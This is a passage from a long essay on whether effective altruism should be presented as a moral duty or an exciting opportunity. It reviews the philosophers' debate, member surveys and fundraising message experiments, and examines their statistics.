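Karnofsky found it hard to engage with such a fundamental transformation, but thought he would face a tough decision and "would have a real chance of opting for the soup kitchen". Katz had also asked whether he would make a sacrifice if he had to. Karnofsky was more certain that he would give up money. He replied that he would not leave GiveWell for an equally interesting job of low social value just because it paid more, unless it paid so much that he could do more good by giving the money away.

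Singer discussed this answer in his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*, in a passage that the EA Forum entry on the two views quotes. He asked why the decision should be tough. If passion guided Karnofsky, he could simply say he would go to the soup kitchen. Singer suggested that Karnofsky hesitated because reason played a role in his decision, "as it should".

Singer is right that something other than the new passion must be holding Karnofsky back, but it need not be a duty. Karnofsky might still care about the people GiveWell's charities help, even though the daily work had come to bore him. In his review *The Most Good You Can Do by Peter Singer*, the philosopher Joel Marks argues that reason must appeal to feelings to have any effect. A donor may learn that the price of granting one dying child's wish in the United States would save fifty children abroad, but if she doesn't care about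 people in other countries, the comparison gives her no reason to switch. On Marks's view, Karnofsky's hesitation could be a conflict between two things he cares about, where he uses reason to see how much is at stake for one of them.

Katz's question also leaves open which passion Karnofsky has lost. If he is tired of GiveWell but still passionate about doing the most good, he would look for another effective job and have little interest in the soup kitchen. If he has lost the passion for doing the most good, his essay gives him no reason to stay. Karnofsky's kind of excitement can keep someone committed through changes of cause, and even makes those changes easier. Sam noted approvingly that GiveWell had stopped recommending VillageReach, one of its former top charities. A donor attached to that charity might have wanted to stay loyal. But excitement cannot support the commitment once it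 is gone, whereas a duty would still apply to someone who no longer felt like helping, though he might ignore it.

Singer and Karnofsky were closer on outreach than this exchange suggests. An early passage of *The Most Good You Can Do* presents effective altruism as a way to find meaning and fulfilment, and reports that many effective altruists feel good in doing good. In a lecture the same year, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) observed that effective altruists promote their way of life as more rewarding than a less altruistic one. He admitted that this might seem paradoxical, but thought it mattered more that people in need got more help. He also argued that doing the most good can itself be one of the projects that shape a life. This resembles Karnofsky's passion, but Singer thought people arguably should adopt the project and let it override their others, while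 Karnofsky had said that he would not give up everything else he enjoyed.

### Galef's case for each side

Galef cited burnout as everyday evidence on one side and queues, litter and chores on the other, and she also presented a philosophical challenge. The opportunity camp says, in effect, "I don't think I have to help strangers, but I like to, especially when I find a promising way of doing it." The obligation camp replies that this expresses a preference and does not show what is wrong with the drowning child argument.

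Galef describes two answers to the drowning child argument. The first is that the argument would require people to give up an absurd amount, though some accept this. The second is that a single child is the wrong comparison, because there are millions of children in ponds and it is less clear that anyone must keep jumping in until she has lost all her possessions. The obligation camp replies that opportunity supporters surely feel obliged not to murder, cheat or steal, and so must explain why they aren't also obliged to give up some luxuries to save a life. People commonly distinguish harming from failing to help, but the drowning child example was meant to challenge that distinction.

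Galef also had the impression that thoughtful groups working to improve the world drift from obligation towards opportunity. If she is right, the members may have changed their minds, perhaps because they found the new attitude easier to live with. A selection effect could also produce this drift. If a group begins with ten people moved by duty and ten moved by opportunity, and six of the first ten burn out and leave but only two of the second, the opportunity-minded share rises from half to two-thirds without anyone changing their mind.

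*The Threat Response to Effective Altruism* supports the first explanation for at least some people. Its author, who promoted effective altruism on the street as a law student, thinks that duty was the framing that first worked on the most committed members, though he suspects that much of its effect even then came from intellectual excitement. He expects duty to fail with nearly everyone else. Most people firmly believe that they are good, and this belief gives them relief from competition over jobs, money and looks, because being honest and kind takes no special talent. When a recruiter implies that goodness also requires ambition, they feel accused and become defensive. He guesses that hardly anyone who is indifferent to effective altruism as a hobby would accept it as an obligation. Hennick seems to be one of the few who would, and the guess is hard to reconcile with the claim that duty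 won over the movement's most committed members.

### Neither duty nor excitement

Nate Soares rejected the opportunity framing with an example. A mad scientist has built a bomb that will destroy Tokyo and linked it to your bank account. A stranger tells you this as great news, because you have a wonderful opportunity to disarm the bomb for just $500. Soares thought this was no cause for celebration, because if saving a life costs very little compared with what the life is worth, something has gone horribly wrong with the world. He allowed that there was some thrill in living at a time when people can still eradicate diseases or affect whether civilisation survives, but he compared it to the excitement of a poker player who has bet everything he owns.

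A reader who liked the opportunity framing replied that Soares had mistaken what the excitement was about. She had long known that the world contained terrible suffering, but had shut away her feelings about it because she thought she could do nothing. She compared discovering effective altruism to hearing that a bomb she already knew about could be disarmed. Another commenter thought the comparison did not fit effective altruism, because the movement's surprising discovery is the bad news that people are dying of things we could prevent for a few thousand dollars.

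Both can be right, because they describe listeners who start with different beliefs. Someone who knows about malaria but thinks aid never works will hear good news. A listener who has never thought about malaria will learn of the deaths and the remedy together, and may find a cheerful tone grotesque. The second situation is common in AI safety, where the recruiter may be the first person to tell a listener that the danger is serious.

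Soares wanted people to drop their obligations and do what they want. He invited those who then found that serving only themselves felt hollow, or that they needed the world to be different, to join the people already working to change it. One commenter objected that sadists could also follow the advice to "do what you want." As a recruiting message, Soares's invitation has more in common with Karnofsky's than Soares acknowledged. Although he objected to the mood of Karnofsky's message, both leave the listener free to decline and depend on what she cares about.

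Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, tried to keep the seriousness of Singer's pond thought experiment without its accusatory tone. His December 2020 essay "Wholehearted choices and 'morality as taxes'" observes that Singer's argument leaves some people thinking of morality as a sort of tax. They see it as taking something away from the part of life where they pursue what they care about, and they wonder how little they can get away with giving up.

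Carlsmith imagines setting off on an autumn walk he has looked forward to all week. He notices a distant commotion by the river but cannot see what it is, and he walks on because the light is fading. Later he learns that a man drowned there, pinned under machinery, while his wife, his son and three other people tried to lift it. One more person might have been enough. Carlsmith mainly feels regret, and he would gladly trade the walk for the man's life. Someone who thinks of morality as a tax might instead be glad that he could not see the man, because he would have had to help, and so he has a motive to avoid finding out. If Carlsmith is right, presenting altruism as a duty could lead some people to stop reading about poverty.

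One reader objected that the walker escapes blame only because he doesn't know what is happening. If a companion with binoculars tells him that a man is stuck, the case turns back into Singer's pond. Recruiters are in the companion's position, since they tell people what is happening and how to help. Another reader pointed out that such emergencies occur on every walk, and imagined gradually becoming impatient with them. Carlsmith had not claimed to solve how much to give. A later essay, *Care and demandingness* (Carlsmith, 2021), argued that the more we see morality as continuous with caring about things in general, the less sense it makes to expect a guarantee that it cannot demand too much. For example, a mother may go without sleep for months to nurse a sick child, although nobody has told her that she must.

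## Defining effective altruism without a duty, and what members said in surveys

Singer, Karnofsky and Soares disagree about whether helping strangers is a duty, an exciting opportunity or neither, but all three endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism. The Centre is a nonprofit that promotes the movement, and MacAskill led the drafting. The definition describes effective altruism as the project of using evidence and reason to benefit others as much as possible. It doesn't include a duty to take part or a standard for how much participants should give up.

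MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates the name "effective altruism" to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people involved in the new Centre chose it democratically. They adopted no official definition, and for several years people supplied their own. Karnofsky defined it as trying to do as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour. Singer defined it as the claim that a minimally acceptable ethical life involves using a substantial part of one's spare resources to improve the world, and that a fully ethical life involves doing the most good one can. Someone who rejected Singer's claim could still do what Karnofsky described.

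MacAskill compares defining effective altruism to engineering, where the aim is to design something useful rather than to discover how the world works. He wanted a concept that fitted what effective altruists were already doing and what their leaders understood by the name, and that would do as much good as possible if the public adopted it. Leaving out a duty was therefore a design choice, not evidence that no such duty exists. He begins the same chapter by listing some of the world's problems and remarking that "surely we have a responsibility to do something about them".

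### Why MacAskill left out the duty

The definition could have included a duty to make sacrifices, such as a requirement that everyone use at least a tenth of their time or money to do the most good. One of MacAskill's reasons for leaving this out is that the movement's leaders did not want it. In a 2015 poll, 80 per cent of them opposed a sacrifice component and 12.5 per cent favoured one. He gives no source for the poll, and Berg tried and failed to trace it. He also does not say how many leaders were polled, but all the percentages he quotes would fit a group of 40, with 32 opposed and five in favour.

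He also points out that members disagree about whether they have an obligation to take part. Some think they do, while others take part because it gives their lives meaning.

His third reason is that leaving out the duty makes the concept acceptable to people with very different moral views. A utilitarian, a Catholic and someone who thinks we have very few moral obligations could all want to know how to do the most good with $1,000. They would probably disagree about how much each of them must give, especially if the rule had to cover people with different incomes and circumstances.

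MacAskill adds that a duty would put some people off. Staff and volunteers at Giving What We Can tried both framings when they asked people to pledge a tenth of their income, and found the opportunity framing much more effective. A proper record of these attempts would be valuable because a lifelong pledge is a far larger commitment than the small donations most experiments measure, but MacAskill calls the evidence anecdotal and gives no numbers. The recruiters may have delivered the opportunity message better because they preferred it, or used it with more receptive people. He also suggests that this framing could explain why Giving What We Can led so many people to take Singer's views on obligation seriously, decades after Singer published them.

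Finally, MacAskill wanted to focus on how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, a question he thinks people have neglected much more than how much we owe. The word "most" in his definition therefore applies only to how well people use the resources they have set aside. A woman who gives $500 a year and looks hard for the charity where it will help most is doing effective altruism, whatever she does with the rest of her salary.

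The definition could also have included a conditional duty, which applies only to people who have decided to help. The philosopher Theron Pummer illustrates the idea with two runaway trolleys, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop only one, and you will lose an arm doing it. Pummer thinks you may refuse to lose the arm, but if you are willing to lose it, you must save the hundred. A fundraiser who agreed with him could say, "You don't have to give, but if you do, you ought to give where it helps most."

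MacAskill left both a duty to sacrifice and a conditional duty out of the definition, though he considers the case against including the conditional duty weaker. In the leaders' poll, 70 per cent wanted a definition without claims about what people ought to do, and 20 per cent wanted one with such claims. He also expected disputes about exceptions, such as when a man who has already given a great deal to the most effective charities wants to give a little to a less effective one that is dear to him.

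The Centre has kept to this approach. Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2025) still describes effective altruism as an "ongoing project".

### What members said

Survey teams have twice asked members of the movement whether they see effective altruism as an opportunity or an obligation. The EA Forum entry on the two views also reports an informal Facebook poll from 2015. The table gives the results and describes the two survey samples as MacAskill and the survey teams do.

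| Survey | Sample | Choices | Obligation or duty | Opportunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2015 | 2,352 self-described effective altruists | Opportunity, obligation, both, other | 21% | 34% | 42% |
| Facebook poll, 2015 | 68 people | Primarily an obligation or primarily an opportunity | 57% | 43% | No figure |
| EA Survey, 2017 | 1,843 members | Opportunity, obligation, moral duty, other | 56.5% | 37.7% | Not offered |

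The 2015 and 2017 figures do not establish whether belief in a duty was growing or declining. In 2015, 21 per cent chose only "obligation" and 42 per cent chose "both", so 63 per cent saw effective altruism at least partly as an obligation. The 2017 figure of 56.5 per cent cannot be compared with either the 63 per cent or the 21 per cent, because people who would have chosen "both" had to choose something else in 2017.

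Assuming nobody changed their mind between the surveys, the 2017 figures would have been 21 per cent for obligation and 76 per cent for opportunity if all the "both" group had switched to "opportunity", and 63 and 34 per cent if they had all switched to a word for duty. The actual results lie between these extremes. They match exactly if 35.5 of the group's 42 percentage points went to "moral duty" or "obligation", 3.7 to "opportunity" and 2.8 to "other". This would mean that most people who see both a duty and an opportunity lean towards duty when they have to pick. But opinions may also have changed, and the two surveys reached different people.

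Gertsch (2017), who wrote up the later survey for Rethink Charity, reported that the share who saw effective altruism only as an opportunity had stayed the same, while the share who saw it only as an obligation had fallen significantly. About as many people chose "moral duty" in 2017 as had chosen "both" in 2015. That implies roughly 42 per cent for "moral duty" and 14 or 15 per cent for "obligation", compared with 21 per cent for "obligation" two years earlier. But "moral duty" was a new option in 2017, and a person who chose "obligation" in 2015 could have switched to it for that reason alone.

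Philosophers generally use "moral duty" and "obligation" interchangeably, but the respondents evidently distinguished between them. Gertsch guessed that "moral duty" had richer connotations and that "obligation" sounded narrow and somewhat negative. Some readers of her report agreed. One thought that others force an obligation on you, whereas you take on a moral duty consciously and even joyfully. A member of the survey team associated obligation with guilt. Another reader saw no difference, and a second member of the team said they were confused about it too. One reader, a non-native English speaker, expected that most other non-native speakers couldn't tell the terms apart. If members of the movement understand the words so differently, a fundraiser's results from testing "you have an obligation" may not apply to "it is your duty".

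The samples are also weak. The group that ran the 2015 survey, .impact, recruited effective altruists wherever it knew to find them and warned that respondents were unlikely to be representative. The Facebook poll had 68 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the 57 to 43 result is consistent with an even split.

Choosing "obligation" in a survey also does not show that someone meets a demanding standard. Respondents to the 2015 survey reported a median donation of only $330 for the previous year, though many had not yet joined the movement when they gave. The median was $1,500 for the 467 who had joined by 2013. Members can evidently feel that they fall short of a standard whether or not anyone calls it a duty. In the same survey, 37 per cent of those who answered a question about insecurity said they sometimes held back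 because they worried about not being "EA enough".

No later EA Survey appears to have repeated the question. The nearest successor is Giving What We Can's *Member motivations survey* (2021), in which 124 people who had pledged rated 25 possible motivations and picked their top three. The two most popular statements both concerned global income inequality, with one presenting being relatively rich as a responsibility to help and the other as an opportunity. Almost half the members put responsibility in their top three, nearly twice as many as chose opportunity. But opportunity had the higher average rating, because a few members rated responsibility very low.

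Based on this result, a recruiter who needs a few very committed people might reasonably prefer the statement that more respondents counted among their main reasons, while one who is writing to a large audience and wants to avoid annoying anyone might prefer the statement that few disliked. But all 124 respondents had already taken the pledge, so the ratings exclude anyone whom talk of responsibility had driven away. The survey also did not ask which message had first persuaded the respondents.

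People may also take part without believing that morality requires anything of them. *Informal Poll on Moral Realism Among EAs at EAG Bay Area* reports that about two in three people polled at a conference said there are no moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone believes or wants. When the poll's organisers asked some of these people why they cared about effective altruism, the typical answer was roughly "I have a preference for it". The poll was small and informal, and someone can reject moral facts and still feel bound by a duty, as Tomasik does. But if the answers are typical, MacAskill's definition describes these people better than Singer's claim about an ethical life.

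### Strict about charities, relaxed about donors

Berg objects that effective altruists are strict about where people should give but relaxed about how much. By their standards, a donor who gives a tenth of his income to a local theatre falls short, but a millionaire who gives a tenth to malaria prevention and spends the rest on yachts does not.

MacAskill might reply that effective altruism is a project, which people may pursue as much or as little as they like. Berg answers that this would not justify a standard of giving a tenth of one's income either. She could take up pottery as a career, a serious hobby or something she does every few months, and nobody would say she has to spend a tenth of her income on it. Someone who has taken the pledge may be obliged to keep her word, but this doesn't explain why the pledge is set at a tenth.

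EA at McGill, a local group, says on its website that some people regard improving the world as a duty and others as an exciting opportunity, and it welcomes readers however they feel. But it also gives a common minimum standard for counting as an aspiring effective altruist, which is to give away a tenth of one's income or noticeably change one's career. The Centre for Effective Altruism also adds guiding principles to its definition, the first of which is commitment to others, and describes the community as people who make benefiting others a significant part of their lives.

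A group can set a threshold for membership without claiming that outsiders owe anything. A running club, for example, may expect its members to run every week without criticising people who never run. But effective altruists do criticise outsiders. Singer has criticised the media magnate David Geffen for giving millions to an arts centre in New York, and MacAskill has criticised the ice bucket challenge, a fundraising craze. Berg argues that such criticism makes little sense if effective altruism is only a project, because people do nothing wrong by failing to share your projects.

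She also argues that leaders and members disagree starkly, since 80 per cent of the leaders rejected a sacrifice component while most members in 2017 chose "moral duty" or "obligation". But the leaders were answering a question about what the definition should contain, and the members were answering one about how they thought of effective altruism. A leader could consistently have given both answers, as Singer believes in the duty and endorsed a definition without it. The surveys do show that a definition treating helping as optional would misdescribe many members.

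Berg notices a similar reluctance to speak of duty in MacAskill's later writing. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* is about people who will live long after us, but despite the title, he almost entirely avoids claiming that readers are obliged to do anything for them. She thinks this branch of the movement concentrates on research into threats such as AI and nuclear war and says little about how much an ordinary person should give.

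### Can supporting a movement be optional?

In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, Brian Berkey argues that the movement must include a duty. He identifies three commitments that effective altruists share: that other people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to help, that everyone's interests matter equally wherever they live, and that we should use evidence to decide how to help. If everyone's interests matter equally, Berkey argues, a rich person does wrong by spending everything on herself or her friends. He does not specify how much she owes, but a multimillionaire who gave away a thousandth of her income could not plausibly call herself an effective altruist, even if she picked an excellent charity.

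He does not think a conditional duty like Pummer's would be enough. If a man may spend his spare money on improving his golf because he cares about golf, he may also give that money to a charity he cares about, even if another would do much more good. Pummer's principle would then rule out giving to a less effective charity only when the donor has no attachment to it, perhaps after seeing a good television advertisement. Effective altruists want to change far more giving than that.

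Berkey argues that a movement that abandons the duty gives up moral persuasion, since it can no longer tell outsiders that they have an obligation to change. He accepts, though, that some potential recruits dislike hearing that they are failing in a moral obligation. He finds it puzzling that someone would commit to a social movement while thinking its values optional, and doubts that anyone in the civil rights or women's liberation movements felt this way. He suspects that many joined because they had become convinced that they had to.

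The movements Berkey cites fought injustices that other people were committing, and most people accept a duty not to oppress others more readily than a duty to give away their money, which weakens his comparison. He also offers no data on what brought people into those movements.

His argument about criticism is stronger, but it counts most against a definition that makes helping optional, and MacAskill's leaves open whether it is. A member who believes in the duty can tell Geffen, on the basis of her own moral views, that his gift was wrong. Another member can count everyone's interests equally when she decides where to donate a tenth of her income, and favour her family with the rest. Neither can claim that the definition proves her right. For the same reason, a recruiter who speaks for the whole movement can honestly say "many of us think this is a duty", but not "effective altruism holds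 that you must".

### Hidden aims and missing purpose

Sebo agrees that calling effective altruism a project helps with the complaint that it asks too much, because anyone who finds a total commitment too demanding can make a partial one. But trying to do the most good might be a bad way to achieve that goal. Utilitarianism could still be true even then, whereas a project that defeats its own purpose when people carry it out would be hard to defend.

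Some indirectness is harmless. A footballer who wants to win the World Cup does better to think about the next pass, but she can still state her aim and plan her training around it. Sebo worries about cases in which the aim almost disappears. If astronomers founded a club to look at planets and called it the string theory club because string theory might underlie physics, new members could fairly feel misled. The problem would be worse if most people who tried to do the most good did it badly and caused harm. Those who could do it well might then have to hide the project from everyone else, and if nobody could do it well, people would have to deceive themselves too. Large deceptions are hard to maintain and likely to come out, and a secret project cannot recruit openly.

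Sebo tentatively answers that effective altruism is only "partly esoteric", like many other projects. Its supporters sometimes need to be discreet, for instance about research that could help someone build a biological weapon, but they can discuss malaria and factory farming with anyone. He also doubts that careful reasoning about how to do good could reliably show that such reasoning fails, yet be unreliable for everything else. He is concerned with hiding the aim of doing the most good, not with Singer's lower public standard.

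In *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism*, Richard Ngo (2021) wrote that he had been hesitant about pitching effective altruism because he was not sure how to summarise it. He found it odd to leave out any statement of what people morally should do when nearly everyone involved believes that morality is important. He worried that movements can fail by demanding too little to give people a strong sense of purpose, as well as by demanding too much. He thought this mattered most for people who are only weakly moved by altruism by default. Leaders are unlikely to be such people, so their intuitions, and presumably their votes in a poll, may be a poor guide to what would attract those who are.

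As a compromise, Ngo proposed that it is "morally important" to contribute much more to the common good if you can do so without major personal sacrifice. He deliberately left open whether morally important acts are obligatory or go beyond duty, and suggested telling newcomers that people interpret the claim both ways. A recruiter could then say something weightier than "here is an interesting project" without accusing people who decline of doing wrong. Ngo admitted that the claim was a little watered-down.

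One reader thought that Todd had already achieved most of this with his claim that anyone who wants to contribute to the common good makes a mistake by not pursuing effective altruism. The reader argued that a listener can avoid this conclusion only by saying that he doesn't care about the common good, which most people would consider wrong. Ngo replied with the example of someone who cares only about the people in his own town. Their welfare is part of the common good, so in one sense he wants to contribute to it, but Todd's claim gives him no reason to help strangers abroad.

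The same reader asked for examples of movements that had suffered from demanding too little. Ngo instead offered new religions, startups and cults as examples of groups that had gained from demanding a lot of early members, because those demands create a strong group bond. Most startups and new religions do not last, so these examples are not much help without a count of the demanding groups that failed. Cults are also an awkward model for a movement that critics already call cult-like.

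## A survey test of both messages, and tests in advertising and mail

MacAskill's anecdotal evidence from recruiters favoured the opportunity framing. In early 2017, a supporter of effective altruism tested both framings in a nationally representative online survey of 1,200 US citizens. The results slightly favoured the obligation framing but are too uncertain to overturn the recruiters' impression. Unlike much larger tests in advertising and mail, however, the survey compared the two framings directly.

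### Three messages in a survey

Three groups of about 200 people read one short message each, and a control group read none. The factual message said that the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for $3,500. The obligation message was a short version of Singer's drowning child argument. The opportunity message was based on a podcast interview with the writer Sam Harris in which MacAskill presented altruism as exciting. The people who read a message rated how compelling it was.

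The experimenter then asked respondents how much they planned to donate in the next 12 months and how interested they were in effective altruism. Respondents could also click links to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation or to look into joining Giving What We Can.

All three messages seemed to lower the share of people who planned to give at least 6 per cent of their income, each by well under one percentage point. This measure is crude, since it would miss a person whose plans rose from 1 per cent to 3.

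Interest in effective altruism varied more. Across the whole sample, the factual message seemed to raise the share of people who were at least somewhat interested in learning more, and the opportunity message seemed to lower it. Among people with a bachelor's degree, all three messages seemed to raise interest, and the factual and obligation messages each raised it by more than 6 percentage points. Among people without a degree, only the factual message seemed to raise interest, and the obligation and opportunity messages seemed to lower it.

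Only ten people clicked on a link, too few to compare the messages. A split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur by chance about a third of the time.

### What 200 people per group can detect

The standard error of a difference measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the experimenter repeated the survey with new people. For a yes-or-no answer, it is √(p(1−p)/n + p(1−p)/n), where p is the share who say yes and n is the size of each group. If half the people in each group of 200 are interested, the standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

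The estimated difference between any two messages therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A real difference would have to be about 14 points for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A message that interested 5 more people in every hundred would be useful to a recruiter, but detecting that difference would take nearly 1,600 people per group. Comparisons with the control group may be a little more precise, with a standard error of about 4 points if all of the remaining 600 respondents were controls.

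The figures for graduates are even less certain. About a third of American adults have a bachelor's degree, so each message probably reached fewer than 70 graduates. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 67 is 8.6 points, which is larger than the 6-point gain in interest. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 23.

The experimenter reported a narrower range, from slightly below zero to more than 15 points. Part of the narrowing came from adjusting for earlier survey answers, including how much people had donated in the past year. The rest came from a multilevel model, which also uses data from everyone else to estimate the effect for graduates. This helps most when a message works in much the same way for both groups. One reader with a statistical background doubted that the model could help much with only two levels of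 education, and others asked for the code and data. The experimenter had used proprietary software and survey data and could not share either, so readers could not check the model.

According to the same analysis, there was about a 90 per cent chance that the best option for graduates was either the factual or the obligation message, rather than the opportunity message or no message. With no information about the four options, that chance would have been 50 per cent, so the survey provided some evidence. But the 90 per cent includes the chance that the factual message was best, so it is not the probability that the obligation message beats the opportunity message.

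The experimenter also concluded that effective altruists are right to aim at educated people. That conclusion depends on whether a message affects graduates differently from everyone else, and the standard error of that comparison is between 10 and 11 points. The experimenter decided before seeing the data to look at graduates, which rules out a search for a favorable subgroup, but the comparison is still imprecise because the group was small.

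The result for donations is also less informative than it looks. If a tenth of people plan to give at least 6 per cent of their income, the standard error is 3 percentage points before any adjustment, and about 2 points if past giving explains half the variation. A single paragraph that persuaded one extra person in a hundred to give that much would be a great success, but this survey would probably have missed the effect. The experimenter later tried similar messages on people taking the EA Survey. The estimated effects of obligation, opportunity and a message about research on happiness on planned donations were all slightly negative, but effectively zero. Those people already knew the movement, so the result is weak evidence about recruiting strangers.

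### Which message was the opportunity?

A reader objected that the factual message was the real opportunity message, because learning that $3,500 can save a life shows people a chance to make the world better. The message labelled "opportunity", in the reader's view, offered them a chance to be a great person. The experimenter replied that the "opportunity" message was close to MacAskill's own framing, though it might sound better from him than in a web survey, and agreed that it was better to emphasise the chance to do good.

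If the reader is right about the label, the opportunity message did about as well as the duty message among graduates and better among everyone else, but if the experimenter's original label is right, the opportunity message did worst in the whole sample.

The factual message does not quite fit either label, because a bare statement of cost can appear in both framings and does not indicate whether readers may decline. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the $3,500 figure, then tell one group that they ought to give and another that they have an exciting chance to. In the survey, the obligation message also described a drowning child, so readers might have responded to the child rather than to the claim that they ought to give.

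The survey measured interest on the day, and the experimenter did not check that people had read their paragraph. Saying that one would like to learn more requires no commitment. By contrast, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, in *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, tested whether a version of the pond argument could persuade people to donate. Interest still has some relevance to careers, because people who eventually move into AI safety usually begin by reading about it, but we cannot tell from the survey how many of the interested graduates went on to read about it.

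### Advertisements on Facebook

The EA Market Testing team was an informal group of marketers, academics and staff from effective altruist organisations. In *EA Market Testing*, Lewis, Reinstein and Freeman announced that the team would test messages in real campaigns, where people do not know they are in a study and have to do something more demanding than answer a question. One broad question they hoped to settle was whether to present effective altruism as "an opportunity to do good or an obligation to do good".

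The team's trial with Giving What We Can ran on Facebook from 30 November 2021 to 18 January 2022. The advertisements offered a free guide to effective giving in exchange for an email address. *Marketing Messages Trial for GWWC Giving Guide Campaign* (Morrissey, Reinstein and Adams, 2022) analysed 682,577 impressions and compared the messages by how many email addresses and clicks each produced per dollar. The cheapest addresses cost $8 each.

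The most successful of seven texts said that only 3 per cent of donors give on the basis of effectiveness, although the best charities can achieve 100 times as much. The least successful said that Giving What We Can had helped more than 6,000 people make a bigger difference. An eight-second video with facts about giving did better than a longer factual video and was much better value than its length might suggest. An 82-second film about Giving What We Can did poorly.

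None of these advertisements told viewers that they had a duty to give, and some were deliberately undemanding. The video for animal lovers told them "You don't have to adopt 100 cats", then said they could give to effective animal charities. Another text said that the world's problems can be overwhelming, but that fortunately we can do a lot to help. Because all the messages in the trial left viewers free to decline, it provides no evidence about whether an obligation message would have done better or worse.

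The trial also lacked random assignment. Within each audience, Facebook's algorithm showed each advertisement to the people it predicted would respond. Suppose it showed one text mainly to retired women, 2 per cent of whom sign up for anything charitable, and another mainly to students, 1 per cent of whom do. The first text would collect twice as many addresses even if the wording made no difference. Showing the texts to more people would not remove this error and would make the wrong answer look more certain. Morrissey and colleagues found extremely narrow statistical intervals for the seven texts, but the intervals do not account for how the algorithm selected viewers. They warned about this and called the trial exploratory.

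In one of the more comparable trials, the winning text did poorly with people interested in poverty or climate change, and with people who resembled Giving What We Can's existing supporters. The researchers wondered whether it succeeded because people wanted to belong to a small group of like-minded people. If so, part of its appeal would be the idea of being special, which is what the reader of the 2017 survey had disliked in the "opportunity" text.

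A commenter who worked in marketing for good causes told the EA Market Testing Team that an email address is not a result unless it leads to a donation or a pledge. A member of the team replied that people do not give their address lightly, and that doing so means more than a click. But he agreed that a Facebook advertisement is a long way from a pledge, which Giving What We Can values at tens of thousands of dollars. Giving What We Can was tracking later donations and pledges, but the published results do not include them.

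### Did the team ever test duty against opportunity?

No one appears to have published an advertising test that compares the two framings. The EA Market Testing Team's *EA market testing (public)*, an online record of its work, describes trials with several organisations, but these compared other things. In February 2022, for example, Giving What We Can spent a week testing five themes on Facebook and Instagram: effectiveness, giving more, values, the organisation's services, and social proof (pointing to people who have already joined). Social proof brought the most visits per dollar. Only weeks earlier, the text about 6,000 people, which also used social proof, had come last. One sentence is evidently a poor test of a whole theme, and the 2017 survey has the same weakness because it used one text for each framing.

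Another trial does bear on the size of the request. From April to July 2021, visitors to Giving What We Can's pledge page were randomly shown one of three layouts. People clicked a pledge button in 2.69 per cent of visits when the page featured the pledge of a tenth and listed the other pledges below it in smaller type. The rate was 2.20 per cent for the original page, which showed three pledges with the tenth in the centre, and 1.71 per cent when a trial pledge of 1 per cent took the central place. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is about two and a half standard errors. Featuring the smaller pledge therefore did not increase clicks, and may have discouraged some people. But these visitors had already come to a page about pledging, so a recruiter cannot infer from the result how much to ask of a stranger. Clicking a button is also a much smaller step than pledging, and the team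 doubted that a change of layout could have so large an effect on such a big decision.

The charity The Life You Can Save, which Singer founded, came closer to testing an opportunity message. In December 2021, it spent about $4,000 on YouTube advertisements aimed at wealthy households in Portland, Oregon. One set of videos explained that you can save lives without being brave, because small sums buy bed nets and other cheap remedies. Other videos compared what a few dollars buy in rich and poor places, or used singing puppets to answer objections to charity. The charity could not track which videos people clicked on, and only one person from Portland signed up for the donation advice the campaign promoted.

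According to the EA Market Testing Team's *Introduction & explanation*, the group has been inactive since about August 2023, and Giving What We Can has taken over parts of its work. Some of its partners did not allow it to publish their trials, so one of those partners may have unpublished results on which framing works better.

The closest published comparison from that circle is Giving What We Can's survey of its members, but its responsibility and opportunity statements differed in more than framing. The opportunity statement described the donor as "lucky" to have been born in a wealthy country, while the responsibility statement used "privileged", which some people may hear as an accusation. The few members who rated the responsibility statement very low may have been objecting to that word.

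### Postcards in Alaska

Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its invested oil revenue ($1,884 in 2014). People who register for it online can pledge part of it to Alaskan charities, in multiples of $25, through a programme called Pick.Click.Give. *Do Appeals to Donor Benefits Raise More Money than Appeals to Recipient Benefits?* (List, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) used the programme to compare two reasons for giving. In the last week of December 2013, some households received a postcard with the slogan "Warm your heart", which appealed to a benefit for the donor. Others received "Make Alaska better for everyone", which appealed to benefits for other people. A control group received no postcard.

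Privacy law kept the researchers from obtaining data for individual addresses, so they randomly assigned whole zip codes to each treatment. The experiment covered more than 540,000 people but only 268 zip codes, so chance differences between zip codes could affect the results considerably. The averages in the table include people who gave nothing.

| | No postcard | "Make Alaska better for everyone" | "Warm your heart" |
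|---|---|---|---|
| Zip codes | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| People registering online in 2014 | 169,441 | 187,468 | 183,215 |
| Share giving in 2013, before the postcards | 4.6% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Share giving in 2014 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Average donation in 2013 | $4.24 | $4.43 | $6.06 |
| Average donation in 2014 | $4.77 | $5.21 | $7.36 |

The 2014 figures alone exaggerate the effect of "Warm your heart", because most of the gap already existed in 2013, before the postcards were sent. List and colleagues therefore compared how much giving changed from one year to the next among people who registered in both years. On this measure, "Warm your heart" raised the average donation by $0.93 relative to the control group, or nearly 20 per cent. "Make Alaska better for everyone" raised it by $0.37, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

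The difference between the two slogans is $0.56 with a standard error of $0.31. The 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to about $1.16, so the result does not establish that one slogan beat the other. Both postcards raised the share of people who gave by the same amount, about 0.2 percentage points, so any advantage for "Warm your heart" lay in how much people gave.

The published version of the study, *An Experimental Test of Fundraising Appeals Targeting Donor and Recipient Benefits* (List, Murphy and colleagues, 2021), revised the effects of "Warm your heart" upwards. The message made people 6.6 per cent more likely to give, and they gave 23 per cent more than the control group. *What Really Motivates Charitable Giving?* (List, Murphy and colleagues) estimated that sending the message to every household would have raised nearly $600,000 more.

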